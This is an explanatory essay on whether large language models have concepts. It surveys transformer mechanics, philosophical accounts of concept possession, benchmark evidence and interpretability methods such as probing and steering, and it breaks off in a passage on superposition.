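# What it means for a language model to have concepts, and at what level they should be explained

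## What a language model is and what "concept" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Nobody writes rules about dogs, justice or the months of the year into the program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts over a very large body of text until the predictions come out well. The resulting systems answer questions about dogs, translate sentences about dogs and explain how dogs differ from wolves, and so people say that such a model "has the concept" of a dog. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers all use that phrase, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. (By convention, capitals mark a concept: DOG is a concept, "dog" is an English word.)

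### One sentence through a model

Before a language model's network processes the unfinished sentence "The dog buried its bone in the", a separate program splits it into *tokens*, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A common word like "dog" is usually one token. Rarer words are split into several, often not where a linguist would split them, so concepts can't simply be tokens. For example, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

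The model then converts each token to its *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) stored for that vocabulary item. The list is the same wherever the token appears, so "dog" in "hot dog" starts from the same numbers as "dog" in the sentence about the bone. Later steps have to distinguish the sausage from the animal.

Those steps happen in a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds two corrections to the vector at each position in the text. If *h* stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the computation runs as follows in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, apart from a rescaling step that they leave out:

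*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the network multiplies the current vector by three stored tables of numbers to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "its", the network compares the query there with the key at every position up to that point and turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another table, and adds the result to the vector at "its". If "dog" has a large share of the mixture, the vector at "its" then carries information about a dog. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table, applies a simple non-linear function to each number,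 and multiplies by a second table. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing information, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final "the" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). "Garden" and "yard" should get a good deal of the probability and "carburettor" almost none. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

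The stored tables are the model's *weights*. Training sets them, and they stay the same whether the text is about dogs or tax law. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*. ("Attention weights", the proportions in the mixture, are activations despite their name, since the network computes them afresh each time.) The distinction matters when asking where in a model a concept could be. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out that a pattern becomes visible in the activations, but the weights dispose the network to produce it. A model can have the concept DOG even if nothing in its activations is dog-like while it processes a paragraph on tax law, just as a person can have the concept without thinking about dogs while filling in a tax return.

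### Pretraining and post-training

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines the two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the network computes probabilities for the next token of a passage from the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The corpus often contains trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given "What do dogs eat?", it might well produce more questions about dogs, because web pages contain lists of questions.

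*Post-training* continues to adjust the same weights, using different material. Developers first train the model on examples of prompts with good responses, then on people's rankings of competing responses. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The weights of a chat assistant therefore depend on raters' preferences as well as on how words are distributed in text.

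A chat assistant is also more than a set of weights. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues for separating the bare model from the system around it, which manages conversational turns and adds text that the user never sees. He holds that anyone who prompts the bare model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of public text. On this view, a correct answer about dogs would be a good prediction of what people write about dogs.

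Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, a model only predicts tokens and cannot have any more sophisticated capacity. The inference fails because the reward doesn't determine how the network achieves accurate prediction. A high probability for "garden" could come from memorised strings of words, or from an internal state that tracks what the dog did with the bone, and only a study of the trained network can tell which. Shanahan's answer is that, whatever mechanisms training has produced, the bare model cannot check its words against anything outside text. That answer seems to avoid the fallacy, but it concerns the model's link to actual dogs and does much less to show that the model contains nothing that works like a unit of thought.

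### Three things that go by the name "concept"

The logician Gottlob Frege complained in 1892 that the sense of the word "concept" was "sometimes psychological, sometimes logical, and sometimes perhaps a confused mixture of both", a line that *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) uses as its epigraph. The meaning was still unsettled a century later. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use the word for internal representations and logicians for sets of real and possible objects, while philosophers of mind have proposed properties, senses, rules of inference and abilities to discriminate. In discussions of language models, three uses cause most of the confusion.

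"The concept of a dog" may refer to what the word "dog" means in English. That meaning belongs to the community of English speakers. Dictionaries record it, and no single speaker can change it at will. A sign that reads "Beware of the dog" carries that meaning though it can't think.

A concept can also be a unit of thought, such as the element DOG that recurs when a person believes that dogs bark, wonders whether the dog is out and hopes to get a dog. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" only in this sense, for a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others. It uses "conception" for the information stored with the concept, such as that dogs bark, what the neighbour's terrier looks like and how it feels to be bitten. Two people can share DOG and differ in most of their conceptions of dogs. Many theorists hold that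 word meanings are concepts in this sense. They may be right, but that is a thesis, and stating it requires first distinguishing word meanings from units of thought.

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, use the word "concept" in a third way. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog". They call any structure in the space of activations a *feature* if it predicts the presence of such a concept and helps cause its expression. In practice, a researcher finds a direction in that space that responds to text about dogs and labels it "dog". The label is a hypothesis, since the direction could turn out to track pets. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz note that a strong response to the bridge would have fitted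 the labels "bridge" and "famous landmark" equally well, so it took further tests to rule those out.

(Machine-learning papers have other definitions too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) a concept is a set of rules for classifying objects, so that "haiku" expresses a concept and "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" does not. On that definition a model could contain a perfectly good dog feature and still get the rule for dogs wrong.)

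The same claim can be true in one sense of "concept" and false in another. "Some concepts have no word in any language" is false of word meanings, almost by definition. It is probably true of units of thought, and Barez and colleagues expect it to be true of neural networks, whose reusable units need not match any human category. Or suppose a laboratory announces that it has deleted the concept of a dog from a model, after suppressing a direction labelled "dog". The announcement is true of the feature, but the meaning of the English word is unchanged. The model may also still sort and reason about dogs, because other structures may produce the same behaviour, as Barez and colleagues caution about a direction that controls refusals. Likewise, a person who credits a model with the concept of a dog because it has a labelled direction, and a critic who objects that nothing in the machine thinks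 about dogs, may both be right. It is clearer to use "meaning" for the word, "feature" for the pattern, and "concept" for the unit of thought.

### What it takes to have a concept

According to one family of views, for a model to have the concept DOG is for it to be able to do certain things, such as tell dogs from other animals and draw the inferences that follow from something being a dog. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, say this view appeals to people who doubt that inner symbols explain anything, since we would still have to explain what gives those symbols their significance.

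A second family of accounts, the default in cognitive science, treats concepts as internal representations. A thinker has the concept DOG if it contains a state that stands for dogs and is a reusable part of many of its thoughts. Margolis and Laurence say a main argument for this view is that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which is easy to understand if they build those thoughts from a finite stock of parts.

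The remaining family of views appeals to interpretation. On these views, a system has DOG if the best overall account of its behaviour credits it with beliefs about dogs. Daniel Dennett observed that it can make perfect sense to say a chess computer thinks it should get the queen out early, though nothing in its program represents any such rule. Millière and Buckner single out Cappelen and Dever among the philosophers who take a related view of language models. Cappelen and Dever start from the everyday practice of counting a model's output as an answer to a question. If that practice is justified, they say, so is crediting the model with the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Crediting it with beliefs means crediting it with concepts too, since nothing can believe that dogs bark without having DOG. This position is stronger than the one Shanahan allows, on which "my phone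 thinks we're in the car park" is harmless shorthand. An interpretationist holds that a system has a belief if the interpretation crediting it with that belief is good enough, and that nothing more is required.

The answers can disagree even about a machine whose performance is flawless. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table of stored exchanges. Because Blockhead could converse about dogs, an interpreter who goes by behaviour alone would have to credit it with the concept DOG. So would a defender of the ability view, unless the view also sets conditions on how the ability works. On the representational view, Blockhead lacks the concept because nothing in its table is a reusable part that stands for dogs. Actual language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they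 produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. But the example shows why good conversation is weaker evidence of concepts than it seems. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) similarly divides its larger question into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act.

Some philosophers say instead that concepts are abstract objects, which exist whether or not anyone thinks with them. Even if that is what the concept DOG is, a thinker would still have to "grasp" it. Margolis and Laurence object that grasping is a metaphor that needs explaining, so the question of what it takes to have the concept remains.

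People also disagree about how far human thinking sets the standard for having concepts. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that this contrast may reveal something essential to the meaning of "concept". In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, where he answers critics of his book on conceptual thought, Nicholas Shea allows that many features of human conceptual thinking could be systematic and important without being necessary for having concepts. If he is right, an odd pattern of errors is evidence that a model lacks concepts only if there is also an argument that the trait it is missing is necessary for having them.

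### Which concept it is

Suppose a model contains a reusable unit that becomes active for text about dogs and guides what the model writes next. On the representational view, at least, this would settle *possession* of a concept but leave open its *content*, which is what makes the unit DOG. The unit could instead be PET, CANINE or, in a model trained on text alone, something closer to THE WORD "DOG". Suppose it also becomes active for a few passages about wolves. Either the unit is DOG and the model has made a mistake, or it is DOG-OR-WOLF and the model hasn't. Facts about when the unit is active can't decide between these descriptions, because both fit the facts equally well.

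The same is true of people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes theories on which people who think arthritis occurs in muscles still have a concept of arthritis, but hold a false belief about it. Similarly, a zoo visitor who calls the hyena a dog has misapplied DOG, not acquired a wider concept that covers hyenas. Concepts can also have the same content without the same internal mechanism. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whom Margolis and Laurence discuss in their 2007 paper, holds that one concept can have different mental representations in different people. If so, two models could share DOG even if no pattern in one resembled any pattern in the other.

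We can then ask three questions about a model that completes sentences about dogs. First, what must the model do, contain, or count as believing on the best interpretation, to have a concept at all? Second, if it has one, what makes that concept DOG? It could be the statistics of the word "dog" in the training text, a place in a theory-like web of claims about animals, a role in inference, or some link to actual dogs. Third, when the model completes a sentence about a dog correctly, should an explanation cite its weights, its features, the algorithm it carries out, or the concept itself?

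## Having a concept as an ability: sorting, inferring and recombining

On the ability view, having the concept DOG means being able to sort dogs from other things, infer what follows from something being a dog, and combine DOG with one's other concepts. A person with the concept groups an unfamiliar spaniel with the dogs and a fox with the non-dogs. When she hears that Rex is a dog, she concludes that Rex is an animal but not that Rex is brown. If she also has the concept DEBT, she can wonder whether a dog could be in debt, even though she has probably never considered the question before.

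The definition has to allow for mistakes, since people who have DOG sometimes take a fox for a dog at dusk, just as people who can play the piano sometimes hit wrong notes. It also needs a list of licensed inferences, and it isn't obvious which ones belong. "Is an animal" surely does, "was once a puppy" could go either way, and "barks" surely doesn't, since a dog that never barks is still a dog. Whether such a list settles which concept someone has is a matter for theories of inferential role. A model that takes in only text can sort descriptions of dogs from descriptions of wolves but can't sort the animals in a park, and this limit matters most for sensory concepts such as RED.

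### The generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans made recombination a requirement on all thought, which he called the *generality constraint*. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. For example, someone who can think that the dog is asleep and that the mayor is in debt can also think that the dog is in debt, even if they don't believe it or have any reason to consider it. Evans exempted predicates of the wrong category for the subject, so a thinker doesn't have to be able to think that the number seven is asleep.

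The constraint rests on Evans's view that a thought exercises several abilities at once. To think that the dog is asleep, a thinker uses one ability to think about the dog and another to think of things as asleep, and each ability is also used in other thoughts. Suppose a parrot squawks "dog asleep" whenever the dog is asleep, but doesn't respond to the dog in any other way, or to other sleepers at all. We would have no reason to credit the parrot with two abilities rather than one. A thinker who satisfies the constraint and has one ability for each of 1,000 subjects and 1,000 predicates can combine those 2,000 abilities into a million thoughts.

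One way to test a language model for this ability is to give it an unlikely combination of concepts. A chat assistant told that the dog is in debt and asked who might be worried should name the dog's creditors. But the right answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because a training corpus of trillions of words may well contain a story about a dog in debt. Researchers therefore train models on small artificial datasets, where they control which combinations the model has seen. For example, a word may appear only as the subject of a sentence in training and only as the object in the test. Success on such tests is called *compositional generalisation*.

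In the results that Millière and Buckner survey, standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into new places within familiar structures, but they fail almost completely when a test requires a new structure, such as a longer chain of phrases like "in the box on the table in the kitchen". Evans's constraint, as he stated it, requires only new pairings of subject and predicate, which the models do well. The failures concern productivity, the capacity to keep building new sentences from a finite stock of words and rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could have this capacity only by implementing a system of symbols and rules.

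The failures may be due to the test itself. Wu, Qiu and colleagues, whom Millière and Buckner cite, traced them to accidents in its notation, such as a chance link between a structure and its position in the line. When the researchers removed these links without changing the meaning, ordinary transformers did significantly better. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, after which it matched people's accuracy on new instructions and reproduced some of their characteristic errors. Critics reply that it fails on trivial variations, such as instructions that call for more repetitions than appeared in its training.

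### Block's table

Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine, is a harder case for the ability view than any of these experiments. If its table holds every sensible conversation up to an hour long, it can reply that a fox is not a dog, that Rex is an animal and that a dog in debt owes money. Its transcript therefore shows sorting, inference and recombination. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that the transcript shows the intelligence of its programmers.

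Evans's constraint helps explain what the machine lacks. If we deleted the entries about the dog in debt, the entries about the sleeping dog would work as before, because no part of the machine serves both. The machine has a great many separate dispositions to print lines containing "dog", but no single ability to think about the dog. A defender of the ability view can exclude the machine by requiring that one ability underlie all the responses. But whether one ability or a million dispositions produced a transcript is a fact about the machine's insides, and the ability view was appealing partly because it didn't require looking there.

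Block's machine would be too large to build, which is another argument that language models are not such tables. If each position in a conversation allowed just ten sensible next tokens, a table of conversations 100 tokens long would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A model with 70 billion weights replies sensibly to far more inputs than it could list, so it must compute its replies from something much shorter than a list of them.

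The size argument doesn't show what that shorter thing is. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who grants that models aren't tables but holds that they *interpolate*, meaning they handle inputs close to their training examples but don't generalise reliably beyond them. This sceptic can point to cases where performance collapses after a superficial change in wording. Because a table, an interpolator and a thinker with the concept can all behave the same way, the useful tests are those on which they would give different answers.

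### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the capacity a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Performance is evidence of competence, but it can overstate or understate it. A student who saw the exam paper in advance can pass without understanding the subject, and a student with a fever can fail despite understanding it.

Both problems arise with models. ConceptARC, a set of puzzles public since 2023, tests 16 concepts such as INSIDE AND OUTSIDE and SAME AND DIFFERENT. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind and tested eight open-weight models on the old set and 1,600 new puzzles. The models averaged 54.39%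 on the old set and 31.18% on the new one. The old puzzles may have been in their training data, though the new ones may also be harder. The scoring could also make a model appear to lack a concept it has. An answer counted as correct only if every cell of the grid matched, so a model that got the rule right but miscopied one cell scored nothing. We wouldn't say that a person who made the same mistake lacked the concept INSIDE.

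The distinction can be abused, because someone determined to credit a model with a concept can blame every failure on performance. The claim that a model has the concept but something got in the way is only a guess until someone names the interfering factor, removes it and sees whether the failure goes away. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with incidental features of notation, which is why their result carries some weight.

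### From a description to a word

A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns the word for it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used this task to test whether models can get from a description to the right concept. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one or more descriptions with their words, then a new description, and checked whether it produced exactly the expected word. The items came from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. The model was right 79.51% of the time with one example and 89.45% with 24, and further examples added little. Another 66 open models showed similar trends, with larger ones generally doing better. Shuffling the words of a description affected the answers, which suggests that the model did more than add up keywords.

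The researchers also tested whether the model works like a lookup table. They paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked for the word that matched the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it shifted to the right word, even though the misleading example was still in its input. This is evidence against a table that maps descriptions to words. Block's table could still produce this result, because its entries are whole conversations and a different set of examples would lead to a different entry, so only the size argument rules it out.

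Xu and colleagues then used the model's activations to predict how people group things. These predictions put objects in the right human category, such as animals or food, 90.64% of the time. They were less accurate for which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, matching the human answer 52.41% of the time. Guessing would match it 33% of the time, and disagreement among people limits the achievable accuracy to about 67.67%. The predictions were worst where people had chosen by colour or texture.

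This is good evidence of sorting, at least for concrete objects and short descriptions, but weaker evidence of inference and recombination. Xu and colleagues warn that models produce text token by token and do not necessarily draw on these representations in doing so. A model could therefore do well on the reverse dictionary task and still misuse the same concept in an essay.

### Robins and penguins

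In experiments from the 1970s, people rated some members of a category as better examples of it than others, such as robins among birds. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the data from three such studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the word vectors of more than 40 models. The k-means algorithm sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) for agreement with the human categories, clusters from the models' stored embeddings scored about 0.45 on average, and those from each model's best layer about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60.

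The models did much worse on typicality. If a model's vectors reflected typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the type behind chat assistants.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by saying that models compress information aggressively, while human categories keep more nuance. They score a way of grouping items, *C*, by adding two costs:

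*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster)

*I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For eight items in two clusters of four, it is one bit. β sets how much the second term matters, and the researchers set it to 1. Clusters from every model had a lower, and so "better", *L* than human categories. But k-means, which produced the models' clusters, picks clusters whose items lie close to their centres, so it keeps the second term low by design. Human categories did not have that advantage, so the comparison is weaker evidence about human and machine thought than it first appears.

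The typicality result is more interesting, but it may reflect single-word vectors more than what a model can do. Xu and colleagues used LLaMA3-70B's activations on full descriptions to predict people's ratings of things on scales such as the speed of animals. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale, with a median of 0.817. Speed is not typicality, but the result shows that graded differences between members of a category can be present in a model even when its word vectors show little sign of them. On the ability view, a more direct test is to ask the model whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. Shani and colleagues studied only vectors, and their method left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

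### Defining well and applying badly

If a person can explain what a haiku is, we normally trust them to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* formalises this assumption. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that marks every relevant string as correct or incorrect, and exactly one interpretation is right. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that no human with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. Keystones work because people misunderstand concepts in orderly ways. For example, someone who thinks haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no human would, a model could answer every question in a human keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

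The researchers used definitions as keystones and asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise instances, produce one to order, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then correctly judged that its own lines didn't rhyme. Across the seven models, 40% of attempts to produce an instance and 40% of edits were wrong. For recognition, the researchers report a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than a coin toss, which means the models got about 27.5% of those questions wrong.

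A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions they can't apply, so defining a concept is no keystone for people either. The critic also complains that the study has no human baseline. Both points are fair. They weaken the claim that no human would give such a mixture of answers, but leave the models' error rates where they were, and the critic also guesses that people would make fewer errors. (The critic halves all the error rates to undo the scaling. Only the recognition scores had been scaled, so the 40% figures stand.)

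These rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do better. Other studies have since found related gaps on different tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares two of OpenAI's smaller models in a game where sellers choose locations in a market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 18.5% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the condition, but acted correctly in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7.4% to 25.9% of cases. In its best condition, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, but the study's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, presumably because it acted incorrectly in some of the cases where it had described a correct strategy.

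*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) went further from familiar material by requiring three models to work out and apply an invented law, under which one rate of decay governs four very different domains. None of 15 trials passed every stage. Typically, a model named the decay correctly but then calculated with a relation from standard physics. Fifteen trials in one invented world is a small sample, and the habit of using standard physics may have kept a model from applying a concept it had grasped.

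The new ConceptARC puzzles give the fullest picture of this unevenness in models from 2026, though the study covers only open-weight models and coloured grids. Each puzzle has ten test grids that follow the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It scored 83.27% on puzzles about CENTER but only 36.27% on SAME AND DIFFERENT and 33.30% on COUNT. It solved at least one grid on 93.21% of the puzzles and all ten on 23.17%, so on about 70% it got some grids right and others wrong under the same rule. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of this, since at least one model solved all ten grids on 68.88% of these puzzles.

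### No concept, part of one, or a different one

Such a record could mean that the model lacks the concept and that its correct answers come from something else. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the researcher Nouha Dziri says that people have to understand a text before they can generate it correctly. She and her co-authors had found that GPT-4 and other models often failed questions about AI-generated text. If models, unlike people, can generate correct text without first understanding it, a model's fluent definition of a haiku may not show that it has the concept HAIKU.

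A second reading is that the model has part of the concept. This suits the ability view, since abilities come in degrees. A child can have some grip on DOG before she knows that dogs are mammals. Mondorf and colleagues trained a model with 18 million weights from scratch on the puzzles. It solved 17.59% of the test grids after three examples of each rule and 77.4% after 24. The share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 2% to 58.3%. It seems odd to say that the model had no grasp of the rule after three examples and a complete grasp after 24. But the researchers suggest that it may have learned shortcuts as well as partial rules from the three examples, and a shortcut that happens to work on some grids isn't part of a concept.

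The remaining possibility is that the model has a different concept and applies it consistently, like the person with the five-eight-five haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tests this by asking a model to produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asking it in a separate query whether the result is an instance. A model with a different but stable concept should agree with itself. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, which looks more like confusion than a private version of the concept. The paper concludes that incoherence is a general problem, but the rate varied a great deal between models. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but got 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the edits wrong, roughly what we would expect from a stable but different concept. Inside the ConceptARC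 models, puzzles cluster more by operation, such as recolouring or removal, than by concepts such as INSIDE AND OUTSIDE, which also gives this reading some support.

R1's agreement with itself could also come from poor syllable counting. If R1 counts badly, it will miscount both when it writes a haiku and when it checks one, even if it has the right concept. Giving R1 the syllable counts would help to decide between these explanations. If the errors disappear, R1 already had the concept. If it still accepts the same wrong pattern, it has some other concept that it calls "haiku".

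## Having a concept as an internal representation

On the representational view, Block's table has no concept of dogs because it has no reusable part that stands for them. So we need to know what it takes for a state inside a machine to stand for anything.

Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models* that the word "representation" in machine learning covers almost any state between a network's input and its output. Philosophers usually set three further conditions: the state should carry information about something, the system should use that information, and it should be possible for the state to be wrong.

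### Information, use and error

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. The standard measure is mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If half the sentences in a corpus have a plural subject, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. An internal state that always matches the subject's number carries the whole bit. A state that matches it 90% of the time, for singulars and plurals alike, carries about 0.53 bits.

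Almost everything carries information about something else. Fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and a street map of Toronto, in Yetman's example, carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Representation therefore also depends on use. Someone can use the map to find their way or to soak up spilled milk, but only the first use depends on how the map relates to the streets. Yetman requires the state to be a cause of behaviour that concerns the thing represented and that persists under small changes of circumstance. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. A person who always aligns the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto.

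A frog's visual system shows why the error condition is needed. Some of its cells respond to small dark things moving across the frog's view, and the frog snaps at those things, which are usually flies but occasionally bees. The response carries information about both, and the frog uses it in both cases. If information and use were enough, the response could stand for FLY-OR-BEE, just as a model's unit could stand for DOG-OR-WOLF. The frog would then never be wrong, because whatever set off the response would count as part of what it stood for. It must be possible to misapply a concept, so there must be some standard by which the response to the bee is a mistake.

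Some definitions of information make it harder to explain how a representation can be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that on Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that a fly is present only if, given that state, a fly is certain to be present, so information can't be false. Dretske allowed for error by basing what a state represents on the information it carried at the end of a learning period. A detector that developed around flies could then later mistake a bee for a fly. Other theories define error differently, but we can start looking for errors inside a model before choosing between them.

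### The keys to the cabinet

After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would wrongly favor "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models generally get such sentences right, and that even models trained only on text in which the verb directly follows its subject can produce the correct verb form when many words separate the two. The network must somehow get information about "keys" to the position where it predicts the verb.

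A researcher can use a probe to test whether a model's activations represent the number of a sentence's subject. They run the model on thousands of sentences, record the activation vector *h* at the word before the verb, and label each vector as singular or plural to match the subject. The probe is a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, which they adjust until *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. (*w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.) They then test the probe on new sentences. Many of these should have two nouns that differ in number, because otherwise a probe that detected the number of the noun nearest the verb would score just as well.

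Probes can recover information that a network's training data doesn't state explicitly. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a case in which researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could then use probes on the network's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Still, a probe's high score shows only that the information is present, and sometimes not even that. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe to identify a character's emotion from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even where the character hid it or talked about something else. With 15 possible emotions, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, while the probe was right between 38.6% and 82.6% of the time, depending on the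 kind of scene. But when the researchers ran it over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little to do with emotion. They suspected that the probe had picked up quirks of its training examples, and did not accept it as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers erase it. If *w* has length 1, they can replace *h* with

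*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

This removes the part of the vector along *w*, so the probe gives the same reading for every sentence. If the model then starts to confuse "is" and "are", and removing an unrelated part of the same size doesn't cause this, the network was using what the probe found. Lasri and colleagues erased number information in a similar way in 2022, and the model got worse at number agreement. Millière and Buckner regard this as strong evidence that the model was using that information.

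Showing that a representation is wrong takes one more step. Suppose the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". A later layer may have mishandled a correct plural number state, or the state itself may have been singular. If the probe indicates "singular", the researcher can set the state to its usual value for plural subjects, leave everything else unchanged and let the computation continue. If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the error was in the state. The evidence for misrepresentation would be stronger if the uncorrected state also made the model refer to the keys as "it", because the model would then be treating the subject as singular in more than one way.

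A sceptic could answer that the state was correct because it stood for the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", which is singular. The sentences that the model gets right can settle this. If the state matches the subject's number in nearly all of them, even when the nearest noun's number is different, then the sceptic's reading removes one error but implies many others.

### Adding concepts together

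Grammatical number has two values, and a single direction is enough to separate them. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, concepts in general work like this. Each has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector for a text is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with two numbers per vector:

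dogs [2.0, −0.3] + jump [0.6, 1.8] = dogs jump [2.6, 1.5]

Nothing in [2.6, 1.5] looks like a dog, but a later layer can easily get the dogs back. If it multiplies the first number by 1.8 and the second by −0.6 and adds the results, it gets 3.78 from "dogs jump", exactly what it would get from "dogs" alone, and zero from "jump". A researcher can also add more of the "dogs" vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called *steering*, or subtract it. (Some features lie along curves rather than straight lines, for reasons that have to do with the training text.)

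If a network only added concept vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum, which wouldn't show who was chasing whom. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine each word's vector with a vector for its role before adding them. In the simplest version, each role has its own positions in the resulting vector. Suppose "cats" is [1.5, 0.4] and "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3]. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" is then [1.5, 0.4, 2.0, −0.3] and "dogs chase cats" is [2.0, −0.3, 1.5, 0.4]. In a real network the positions would be mixed together, so nobody could see them by looking at the numbers, but simple arithmetic could still separate them.

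To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the activations of seven language models, then replaced the models' own vectors with the equation's output. The models behaved much as before. The researchers also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation worked for "scientist" as a subject even when they had fitted it only to sentences where the word had other roles. The tasks came from arithmetic, logic, code and language, where structure of this kind is most useful, so the result may not hold for everything a model does. But this structure is the internal counterpart of Evans's requirement, because the same element appears in different thoughts and the network distinguishes the roles it plays.

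### Crowded neurons and unfamiliar features

A single neuron, meaning a unit that contributes one number to the activations, often responds to several unrelated things, so interpreting a model takes more than listing a concept for each neuron. The usual explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions for them.

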